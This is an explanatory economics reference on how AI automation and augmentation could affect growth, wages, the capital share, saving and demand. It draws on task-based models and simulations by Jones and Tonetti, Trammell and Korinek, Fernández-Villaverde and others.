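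Automation can continue under these conditions without speeding growth up. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it move to the tasks that still need people. Suppose people are equally productive at every task, and β is the share of tasks that machines do. The concentration of workers on fewer tasks then multiplies their effective productivity by:

(1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this multiplier grows by x ÷ (1 − σ) a year. With σ at 0.5 and x at 1 percent, it grows by 2 percent a year. Because x is a fraction of the tasks that remain, the same growth requires fewer newly automated tasks each year. To keep x at 1 percent, machines must take over another 0.5 percent of all tasks in a year when they already do half of them, but only 0.1 percent when they do 90 percent. Growth can therefore stay constant while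 automation approaches, but never reaches, 100 percent.

The capital share can stay constant too. Each newly automated task raises it, but tasks that machines already do become cheaper, and with σ below one, firms spend a smaller share of their budgets on them. Aghion and colleagues give conditions under which these two effects balance, with a capital share well below 100 percent even when automation is nearly complete. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu extended the model in 2024 by letting machines improve at different rates in different tasks. Jones and Tonetti explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the balance can then hold even when automation is far from complete.

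Computers are an example of the second force. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers became widespread, but their price fell faster than their use grew.

With AI, the spread of automation and the cost disease need not balance. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data. In the model, firms put relatively more capital into the tasks with the least data, so machines keep getting better at the tasks they are about to take over. The spread of automation then outweighs the cost disease, and capital's share of income rises even though tasks complement one another.

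### If AI only augments workers

Under pure augmentation, AI improves people's work but takes over no further tasks. Machines may keep improving at the tasks they already do, but with σ below one, those tasks make up a shrinking share of spending. In the long run, output per person grows only as fast as people improve at their own tasks. If they improve faster at some essential tasks than at others, growth eventually slows to the rate of improvement at the slowest-improving tasks.

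A better tool therefore raises output per person once, and only a continuing stream of better tools can sustain faster growth. To keep output per person growing by 2 percent a year, AI would have to make people 2 percent more productive every year at every essential task. The 30 percent cost saving that Korinek and colleagues start from would provide about 18 years of such growth, if it reached every task.

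The time a person needs for a task may limit how much AI can raise their productivity. The lawyer in the earlier example, who has to spend ten minutes checking each hour-long review, can become at most six times as productive. Productivity growing at 3 percent a year would reach that limit in about 60 years. Removing the check would be automation. Quality has no such obvious limit. An hour with a doctor could keep becoming more valuable if AI continued to find better treatments for the doctor to prescribe.

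Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that, without a computer, a graduate today would be "probably not much better" than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays. In their model, a better computer improves the tasks it does, and a worker gains only because those tasks complement the worker's own. Much of what people would call help from AI therefore counts as automation of small tasks.

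Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti may be too pessimistic. People often use AI jointly with their own work on a task, so better AI could raise their productivity in exactly the tasks that hold growth back. Augmentation would then be a larger source of growth than Jones and Tonetti allow, but only as long as the person's own part of the task did not become the next weak link.

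### Why the switch to a machine adds nothing at first

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Their first result is that switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch.

Suppose a lawyer's review of a contract always costs $120, while the cost of a machine's review falls by 5 percent a year. A firm switches to the machine when the machine's cost falls to $120, so it saves nothing at first. A year later it pays $114 per review, and after ten years about $72. All of the saving comes from improvements in the machine after the switch, but the firm benefits from them only because it switched.

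This result requires the machine's cost to fall smoothly past the worker's. But a new AI system may do a task for the first time at a cost of $80, which saves the firm $40 at once, as in the earlier examples. If AI gains new abilities in large jumps, the switch from workers to machines will itself add more to TFP than it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

With smooth switching, TFP growth has two parts:

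TFP growth = improvement of people and other sources + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 at 1.2 percent a year, the first part at −0.1 percent and the capital share at 0.35. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

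Nobody has measured these rates of improvement directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them. Labour's effective productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year economy-wide, and they estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4 percentage points of growth, which leaves −0.1 percentage points for better workers and all other sources. Faster improvement in machines must then account for nearly all TFP growth.

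The inference also assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard for them. Hard tasks take people a lot of time, so machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labour.

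### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much TFP growth American business would have lost if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. It would have lost at least 87 percent. By this reference's calculation, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent over 73 years instead of about 140 percent.

The loss is so large because the tasks machines did in 1950 would have become extremely cheap. Spending would have moved to human tasks, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. Even very fast improvement in machines would then have added little to total output. In farming, the loss is 28 percent of TFP growth since 1950. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of the growth in retail and software, and 20 percent of the growth in the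 computer industry.

This calculation assumes that people and machines would have improved as fast as they actually did. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. If machines could not take over new tasks, inventors might have worked harder on tools that help people, and the loss would have been smaller.

A more serious weakness is how Jones and Tonetti measure automation. They asked Deep Research, an AI research tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT, to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. They then averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

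The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly improvement of people and other sources, at most | Machines' yearly lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version (σ = 0.3) | −0.1 percent | 3.6 points | 87 percent |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 percent | 2.2 points | 57 percent |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 percent | 6.2 points | 134 percent |
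| Half as much automation (σ = 0.3) | 1.1 percent | 0.1 points | Not reported |

If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, people and other sources could explain nearly all TFP growth, and machines might have improved barely faster than people. An error of that size is possible because few records exist of how much of each task machines did in the 1950s.

The row for σ at 0.5 implies that people became worse at their tasks, or that other sources reduced productivity, by at least 0.9 percent a year for seven decades. Jones and Tonetti mention worse allocation of resources between firms as one possible cause, but such a large and lasting decline would be surprising. If σ is 0.5, ChatGPT's estimates of the speed of automation are probably too high.

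The estimates have also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at least 5 points faster than people, and that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. They called the use of ChatGPT the paper's "weak link". The evidence supports the claim that machines improved faster than people in computing, where prices fell sharply, but it is much weaker on how large the difference was across the whole economy.

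### What if AI made some tasks free?

The weak-link argument does not depend on these historical estimates. One way to test it is to suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while productivity at the others stays the same.

Let F be the amount of work done in the tasks that become free and R the amount done in the rest, with a and b as their weights. Let e stand for (σ − 1) ÷ σ, which is negative when σ is below one. Then:

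output^e = a × F^e + b × R^e

Before the change, the first group's share of spending, s, equals a × F^e ÷ output^e. As F grows without limit, F^e shrinks to zero because e is negative. Only b × R^e is left, which is 1 − s times the old total. Solving for output gives:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third, because workers receive about two thirds of GDP and perhaps half of that pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. The last column of the table is original to this report.

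| σ | Free software | Free cognitive work | Free cognitive work, with the freed workers in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9 percent | +19 percent | +48 percent |
| 0.5 | +2.0 percent | +50 percent | +100 percent |
| 0.75 | +6.2 percent | +238 percent | +368 percent |

The formula holds R constant, so lawyers and programmers whose work becomes free add nothing to the rest of the economy. In the last column, they instead move into the remaining human tasks, which doubles the labour there. This assumes that they are as productive as the people already doing those tasks and that the capital stock stays the same. At σ = 0.3, the gain rises from 19 to 48 percent. The true figure would probably be in between for some years, since a lawyer needs time to retrain as an electrician.

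These are level effects. In the Conversable Economist commentary *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, the 48 percent gain would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling it. Over 40 years, it would add about 1 point a year. Either increase would be large by historical standards, but both assume that AI makes a third of the economy free.

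### Three long-run paths

Growth over longer periods depends on whether machines keep taking over further tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

In one scenario, machines can never do some tasks, for example 5 percent of them. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might include calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Making the other 95 percent infinitely productive would multiply output by 20^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and 20 when σ is 0.5. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, just as under pure augmentation. The capital share would fall to zero, so workers would receive all income.

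In the opposite case, machines can do every task by some date, and growth explodes after the last task is automated. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth may then settle at a steady rate or explode, even if the capital share stays constant.

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to estimate how long these changes would take. Part of output funds new ideas, which improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The simulations start in 2020 with σ at 0.3 and use two rates of machine improvement.

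In the slower simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the historical estimate for private business. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three cases are nearly identical for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes almost no difference to growth this century. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk on the earlier draft, puts the growth explosion under full automation about two centuries away.

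Part of this small acceleration comes from a fading drag on growth, not from AI. To match the historical data, the model includes a drag of 0.6 percentage points a year from other sources of productivity. Jones and Tonetti assume this drag shrinks slowly to zero, which raises growth even without faster automation.

In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they do in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date should be read as the point where the model stops applying. Even in this simulation, weak links delay the explosion by about four decades.

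The American economy is not on the faster path so far. Growth in the simulation is already 4.2 percent in 2020, whereas actual output per hour rose only 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The simulation could still describe what happens if machines begin to improve as quickly as it assumes, but its dates would be later.

### How much depends on the elasticity?

Both simulations use a σ of 0.3, lower than the 0.5 and 0.8 in the models described earlier. Jones and Tonetti base their choice on studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour. One review of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, while two other recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates. When capital becomes cheaper, they reason, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than they are.

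The history of computing supports a value of σ below one. The better evidence is that the share of income going to computers has fallen, since it would have stayed constant if σ were one. The data on that share were published in 2024, before most of the recent boom in data centres. The increase in computing power is weaker evidence. If σ were exactly one and computers always received 3 percent of income, a 100-million-fold increase in computing power would have raised output by about 74 percent, or 1.1 percent a year over fifty years, which is compatible with growth of 2 percent a year.

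A modest increase in σ could change the slower simulation completely. For the intermediate case, Jones and Tonetti give a rough measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

strength of feedback ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Growth settles at a steady rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and total output growing by 3 percent, the number is (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or just under 1. The exact value in the model is 0.95. Growth would reach 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time.

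With σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives (0.5 + 3.4) ÷ 3 = 1.3, so growth would explode. With σ at 0.3 and half the automation rate, it gives about 0.57, and growth would settle at about 1.3 percent. These are this reference's own calculations, and they are rough because a full recalculation would change other values in the model too. Even so, plausible errors in σ and the automation rate could turn a slow acceleration into an explosion or remove it. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is more secure than any prediction about the long run, because even a strong feedback takes time to build up.

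### Could AI break with past patterns?

Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on data that end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much work. Coey argues that information from the past few years should change the model itself. For example, new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back, because those tasks become the most expensive.

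To speed up growth by removing weak links sooner, AI would have to make research on the hardest tasks more productive than before. Firms already had an incentive to direct research at weak links, and the historical rate of automation includes whatever progress that produced. Coey thinks AI could plausibly make this research more productive, because it helps scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. How automating research itself affects growth is a separate question from the weak links in producing goods.

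Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, alongside people and ordinary machines. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, but only in tasks that digital workers can do. Jones and Tonetti's model already treats an AI system that does a lawyer's task as capital, which firms can build more of. The practical disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks at a competitive cost. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than modelling them.

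The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as better ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor, instead of by hand. They point out that when every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output. The model therefore omits the new human tasks that support wages in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. If new products create essential tasks that only people can do, such as checking AI systems, those tasks could become weak links too.

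### Could robots remove the weak links sooner?

Many of the tasks that seem hardest to automate are physical, so robots may matter more than the exact value of the elasticity σ. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. It argues that σ will stop mattering much once people are no longer the weak links. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation from a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's work.

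The argument rests on current AI systems' ability to transfer what they learn from one task to another, whereas older machines did one job each. AI can also complete much longer computer tasks than it used to, and Bayesian Investor expects the same progress in physical work. On this view, robots need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware improvements, but no major new ideas.

Bayesian Investor expects machines to do nearly all the tasks that matter for growth by around 2030. If this is right, extrapolating the historical rate of automation would be badly misleading. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If that share kept falling at its historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 41 years to halve. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would take about 17 years, so 9 percent of tasks would still need people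 in 2040.

The evidence for such a fast change is stronger for work on computers than for physical work. A robot that can do a task in a laboratory may still cost more than a worker, and rewiring old buildings would require many reliable robots that can handle differences between buildings. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. General-purpose learning could shorten that delay for other machines, but factories would still have to build the machines and firms would have to learn to use them.

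Robots would not remove every weak link. Bayesian Investor expects limits on growth to remain after 2030, probably including energy. Conversable Economist adds that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems may be slow to change. Even if a robot could wire a new factory in a day, the owner would still need a site, materials, a power connection and permission to build.

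## What happens to growth if machines can do every task?

As long as some essential tasks need people, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, because an economy can't build more people to work with the added machines. If machines could do every task at a competitive cost, including building machines, this limit would disappear, and doubling the number of machines would double output.

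Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, start from the case in which a machine can replace a worker in any task:

output = (A × machines) + (B × workers)

A is what one machine produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Because the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays the same, output becomes nearly proportional to the number of machines and the labour share falls towards zero. If the output consists of machines, A is the number of new machines one machine builds in a year.

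### How fast would machines multiply?

Suppose an automated economy has $100 of machines, which produce $50 of output a year. The owners invest 30 percent of that output, or $15, in new machines, while $5 of the old ones wear out. The stock rises to $110 and next year's output to $55, so the economy has grown by 10 percent. It can repeat this every year. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the general rule:

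growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation rate

In today's economy, growth would eventually stop if it came only from investing a share of output, called the saving rate, in new capital. With a capital share of 40 percent, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 32 percent, so each dollar of capital produces about a third less than before. Eventually investment only replaces the capital that wears out. Under full automation, output per dollar of capital doesn't fall.

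| Saving rate | Yearly output per $100 of capital | Depreciation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent | $29 | 5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 23 percent | $50 | 5 percent | 6.5 percent |
| 23 percent | $100 | 5 percent | 18.0 percent |
| 50 percent | $29 | 5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 56 percent | $50 | 10 percent | 18.0 percent |

The top row is close to present conditions. Korinek and colleagues value American capital at about three and a half years of output, which gives $29 of output per $100 of capital. At that ratio and an ordinary saving rate, a fully automated economy would grow more slowly than the American economy does now, unless its technology also improved. Fast growth requires machines that produce far more per dollar than today's capital, or much higher saving.

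The bottom row comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do all human work. Latham-Proença uses their 18 percent as a benchmark, not an empirical estimate. He sees no credible figure for the output per dollar of capital consisting of robots, data centres, power systems and mines.

The formula gives steady growth because it holds the quality of machines constant. If machines keep improving, the growth rate rises. Suppose output per $100 of capital starts at $29 and rises 5 percent a year, with saving at 23 percent and depreciation at 5 percent. Growth then starts at about 7 percent and reaches about 18 percent after 20 years. A growth rate that keeps rising is explosive growth in the strict sense, and steady improvement in machines is enough to produce it even if research doesn't speed up.

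Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can lead to full automation even if machines don't get cheaper. If a machine could do any job for $60 an hour, a firm paying its workers $40 wouldn't use it. But if wages grew by 2 percent a year, the machine would become the cheaper option after about 20 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth and a collapsing labour share at some point, provided that machines able to do all work are possible at some price. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* produces runaway growth in a similar way. People and machines complement each other at any given moment, but growing stocks of data and capital keep widening the range of tasks that machines do.

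### Natural resources and returns to scale

An automated economy would still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add them to the model as a single resource in fixed supply that always receives the same share of income. This gives a version of Zeira's formula from the previous section:

long-run growth = yearly improvement in technology ÷ resource share of income

If scarce resources receive 5 percent of income and technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth eventually reaches 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent in an economy where capital receives a third of income and workers receive the rest. Scarce resources prevent the growth rate from rising forever, but it can still become very high.

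A high long-run growth rate in a model is no guide to the next few decades, because growth may take much longer than that to speed up. By this reference's calculation, an automated economy that saves 23 percent of its output, starts with $29 of output per $100 of capital and improves its technology by 1 percent a year would grow by only about 2.5 percent a year at first. It would take more than a century to reach 10 percent, because output per dollar of capital would have to double first and would rise by less than 1 percent a year.

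Resources would be a harder limit if machines could not substitute for them at all. Their share of income would then rise towards 100 percent, and output would grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to use resources better. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future. Resources' share of income is below 5 percent and not clearly rising, rare-earth metals are common in low concentrations, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

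If energy use grew in step with output, a factor of 5,000 would last about 430 years at 2 percent growth, but only 47 years at 20 percent. Shortages could come much sooner, because power stations and mines take years to build. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that economies can hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run, but can do so more easily over longer periods. A sudden boom would therefore run into limits that more gradual growth could avoid.

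Increasing returns to scale would have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers would bring them back. Twice as many workers and machines could produce twice as much with existing ideas, and they could also find new ideas, which everyone can use at once. According to a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Trammell and Korinek cite, growth slowly accelerated for most of human history because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Richer societies no longer have more children, but they could build more AI workers. The strength of the effect depends on how well those workers could do research.

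### Would wages rise or fall?

Workers could still earn a good income with a labour share near zero if total output were enormous. In the simplest equation above, a worker always adds B to output, so the wage stays at B however many machines there are. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, because adding machines makes the remaining human advantages more valuable.

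Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up. Immigrants with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, though some of those workers earn less.

Wages can also fall outright. Suppose robots work by themselves in one sector, while people work with equipment such as tools and vehicles in another. If robots become more productive, investors move money from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, which leaves people with less equipment to work with. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, doubling robots' productivity cuts the wage by 29 percent, unless people's own productivity improves. Caselli and Manning's result that automation cannot lower the average wage requires an unchanged return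 on capital, so it does not apply here.

The table gives Trammell and Korinek's results for technology that improves only machines.

| | No resource limit | Resources receive a fixed share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Wages rise rapidly | Wages rise or fall |

In the last case, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is less than 1 divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 5 percent, the threshold is 20, so wages would fall only if people and machines were almost interchangeable.

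Korinek and Suh simulate the transition. Trammell and Korinek report that wages in the simulation first rise and then fall to a low level. Wages rise while automation concentrates workers on fewer and fewer tasks, each of which is essential. They fall when the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than firms can build machines to do them. People and machines then work on the same tasks, and a person earns only what a machine would. Trammell and Korinek are more confident in the early rise than in the size of the fall, because two versions of the model that fit past data equally well can imply very different wages after full automation.

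In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo concludes that the final wage equals the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. Suppose a chip with that capacity rents for $2 an hour and AI software uses it as efficiently as a brain would. No firm would then pay more than $2 for an hour of purely mental work, even legal work that costs $120 an hour today. The $2 would buy more than it does now, because legal advice and much else would be far cheaper.

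Labour's share of income would shrink even if this wage stayed constant, because computing capacity can grow relative to the fixed number of human brains. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months, and at the same pace it would match the brainpower of 8 billion people in about eight years.

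Restrepo's wage applies to work where buyers care only about the result. Trammell and Korinek point out that people may still want humans in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Horses and sailboats provide a much smaller share of transport than they once did, but total spending on them has not approached zero. The price of such human work will depend on future tastes, which none of these models can predict.

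### The case against double-digit growth soon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and others in the industry have suggested even higher rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that a textbook model can produce such rates, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

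They recommend first considering the income levels that growth rates imply. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, income is ten times as high after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year up to 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites an interpretation of the odds as four to one against such growth, so someone betting on it would break even on average if its probability were one in five.

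Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: rapid automation across the whole economy, continued spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investors, no economic destruction from AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

The limited adoption described earlier supports them on the speed of automation. But some models produce rapid growth well before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Latham-Proença's calculator gives lower growth. Automating half of the work people now do raises growth to 7.7 percent, and automating three quarters raises it to 12.1 percent. If full automation takes 15 years, as he assumes, growth passes 10 percent after about nine.

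Latham-Proença chose the 15 years as a rough judgement. He also sets the elasticity of substitution across tasks at one. With the lower value that Jones and Tonetti use, weak links would delay most of the gain until people had almost no essential tasks left.

Consumers might also spend a growing share of their money on work that still needs people, as in the Baumol effect. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires human labor. If capital receives 40 percent of the income from consumer goods and the stock of machines grows by 18 percent a year, consumption grows by only about 7 percent a year.

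GDP might also not reflect the change. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can predict little about measured growth from theory alone once full automation brings new products. Moll could therefore win the bet even if AI had transformed most people's lives.

Cyberattacks are a weaker objection to sustained growth. An attack that destroyed 5 percent of output would lower growth by about five points that year, but recovery would raise it afterwards. Attacks would have to destroy a rising share of output, reaching about 40 percent, to keep growth five points lower for a decade. Attacks could do more harm indirectly, if they made firms and governments unwilling to give AI control of factories and power grids.

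Rapid growth does not strictly require explosive technological progress, because Korinek and Suh get growth of 18 percent from capital alone. But at a saving rate of 23 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 10 percent requires $65 of output per $100 of capital, more than twice today's figure. It is hard to see how capital could become that productive within 15 years without much faster research. The alternative is much higher saving.

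The five conditions are also connected. AI that could run research by itself would probably speed up automation and make investment more profitable. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give 8 percent.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals. They concluded that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration in growth. This makes explosive growth plausible, but doesn't show that it is likely by any particular date. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject in Asterisk, Besiroglu adds that growth sped up after both the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have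 often grown by more than 10 percent a year.

Catch-up growth is useful evidence that builders, managers and governments can keep pace with a rapidly expanding economy. But the countries that were catching up copied existing technology and could buy machines from abroad, while the leading economies would have to develop the technology and build the machines themselves. For the next decade, Moll and Imas have the stronger case, because their opponents have to assume automation far faster than any observed so far. Their argument is much weaker for later decades, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

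### Who would pay for the machines?

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who published *Saving for the Machines* in November 2026, has shown how much growth depends on saving. In a simulation described in EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), growth reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally. With the same technology, it reaches only 2.2 percent if saving stays at 23 percent, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025.

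The formula above gives a rough estimate of the extra saving needed. With depreciation at 5 percent, growth of 2.2 percent at a saving rate of 23 percent implies about $31 of output per $100 of capital. To grow by 11.7 percent with the same machines, the economy would have to save about 53 percent of its output. That is close to the 56 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario, although Fernández-Villaverde's model is more complicated than the formula.

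Households might save that much because the return would be so high. Latham-Proença gives the rule that determines growth in Korinek and Suh's model when households plan ahead:

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ curvature

Impatience is the yearly discount that people apply to future consumption. Curvature measures how quickly people value extra consumption less as they become richer. With Korinek and Suh's values, growth is (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18, or 18 percent a year. If curvature were 4 instead of 2, households would save 38 percent of output and growth would be 9 percent. Nobody has observed how a whole country saves when capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, so curvature could be high enough to halve the forecast.

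Saving on this scale would also reduce consumption at first. If investment rose from 23 to 56 percent of output overnight, consumption would fall by 43 percent and, at 18 percent growth, take a little over three years to recover. A single country could borrow abroad to limit the drop, but the world as a whole could not.

People without savings would bear the loss and miss most of the gain. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, households that live hand to mouth lose the equivalent of two fifths to two thirds of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on its previous trend would temporarily cost up to a fifth of GDP. If the government took that money from people who would otherwise invest it, growth would be slower.

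In the model, the yield on ten-year bonds after inflation jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives. The actual American yield was 2.77 percent on 20 October 2026. The model starts from a higher yield, so the two levels are not directly comparable, but investors don't appear to be pricing in anything like a jump of 8.5 points.

Fernández-Villaverde finds that saving rises mainly because more income goes to owners of capital. Saving could fall instead if those owners spent their income. Suppose $100 of capital produces $50 of output a year, 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, workers save 30 percent of their wages and owners save nothing. With a labour share of 60 percent, the economy saves 18 percent of its output and grows by 4 percent a year. If automation cuts the labour share to 10 percent, the economy saves only 3 percent of its output and shrinks by 3.5 percent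 a year, even though its capital is as productive as before.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) presents a fuller model of this kind. People work and save when young, then live off their savings when old. Some of the young write software. If software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more, because their work keeps its value. But old code piles up and competes with new code, so programmers' pay falls and many move into services, which lowers other people's wages there. The next generation earns less, so it saves less, and the capital stock shrinks.

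In one simulation from *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, as summarised by Imas, national income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. The capital stock ends up 65 percent lower and wages 25 percent lower. In another simulation, where the young save 85 percent of their income instead of 20 percent, people are permanently better off. The older generation gains in both cases, so the worse outcome doesn't require anyone to choose irrationally. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully targeted redistribution can protect later generations, but that a less targeted policy, such as forcing firms to make their technology open source, can make matters worse.

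Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save a larger share of their income than people who live off wages. This favours Fernández-Villaverde's higher growth rate over the decline in Benzell and colleagues' model. The decline would also be slow enough for governments to respond, since each period in that model lasts 30 to 40 years.

Output could shrink for a different reason before full automation. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, study junior jobs that prepare people for more productive work later. If machines take over the junior tasks, people earn less when young and wait longer for a career to pay off, so fewer of them start one. The economy then runs short of experienced workers. If the machines save little money, output is lower in the long run than it would be without them. This is a practical concern because employment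 of young Americans has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. It would matter less under full automation, when firms would no longer depend on experienced people.

### Who would buy the output?

Saving can also be too high, if nobody wants to invest it. In Imas's model of a collapse in demand, firms produce only what people will buy. Before AI, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Together, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also consume a baseline amount of 38 whatever their income, so that:

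output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − spending per extra dollar) = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People now spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar of income. They already have most of what they want, so lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. The machines could produce far more than before, but the economy's sales have fallen by almost half.

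The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods become cheap. By this reference's calculation, output would stay at 100 if baseline consumption doubled to about 76 instead of rising to 40. The model also leaves out investment, so money that the owners save disappears from the economy. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, that saving pays for new machines and drives growth.

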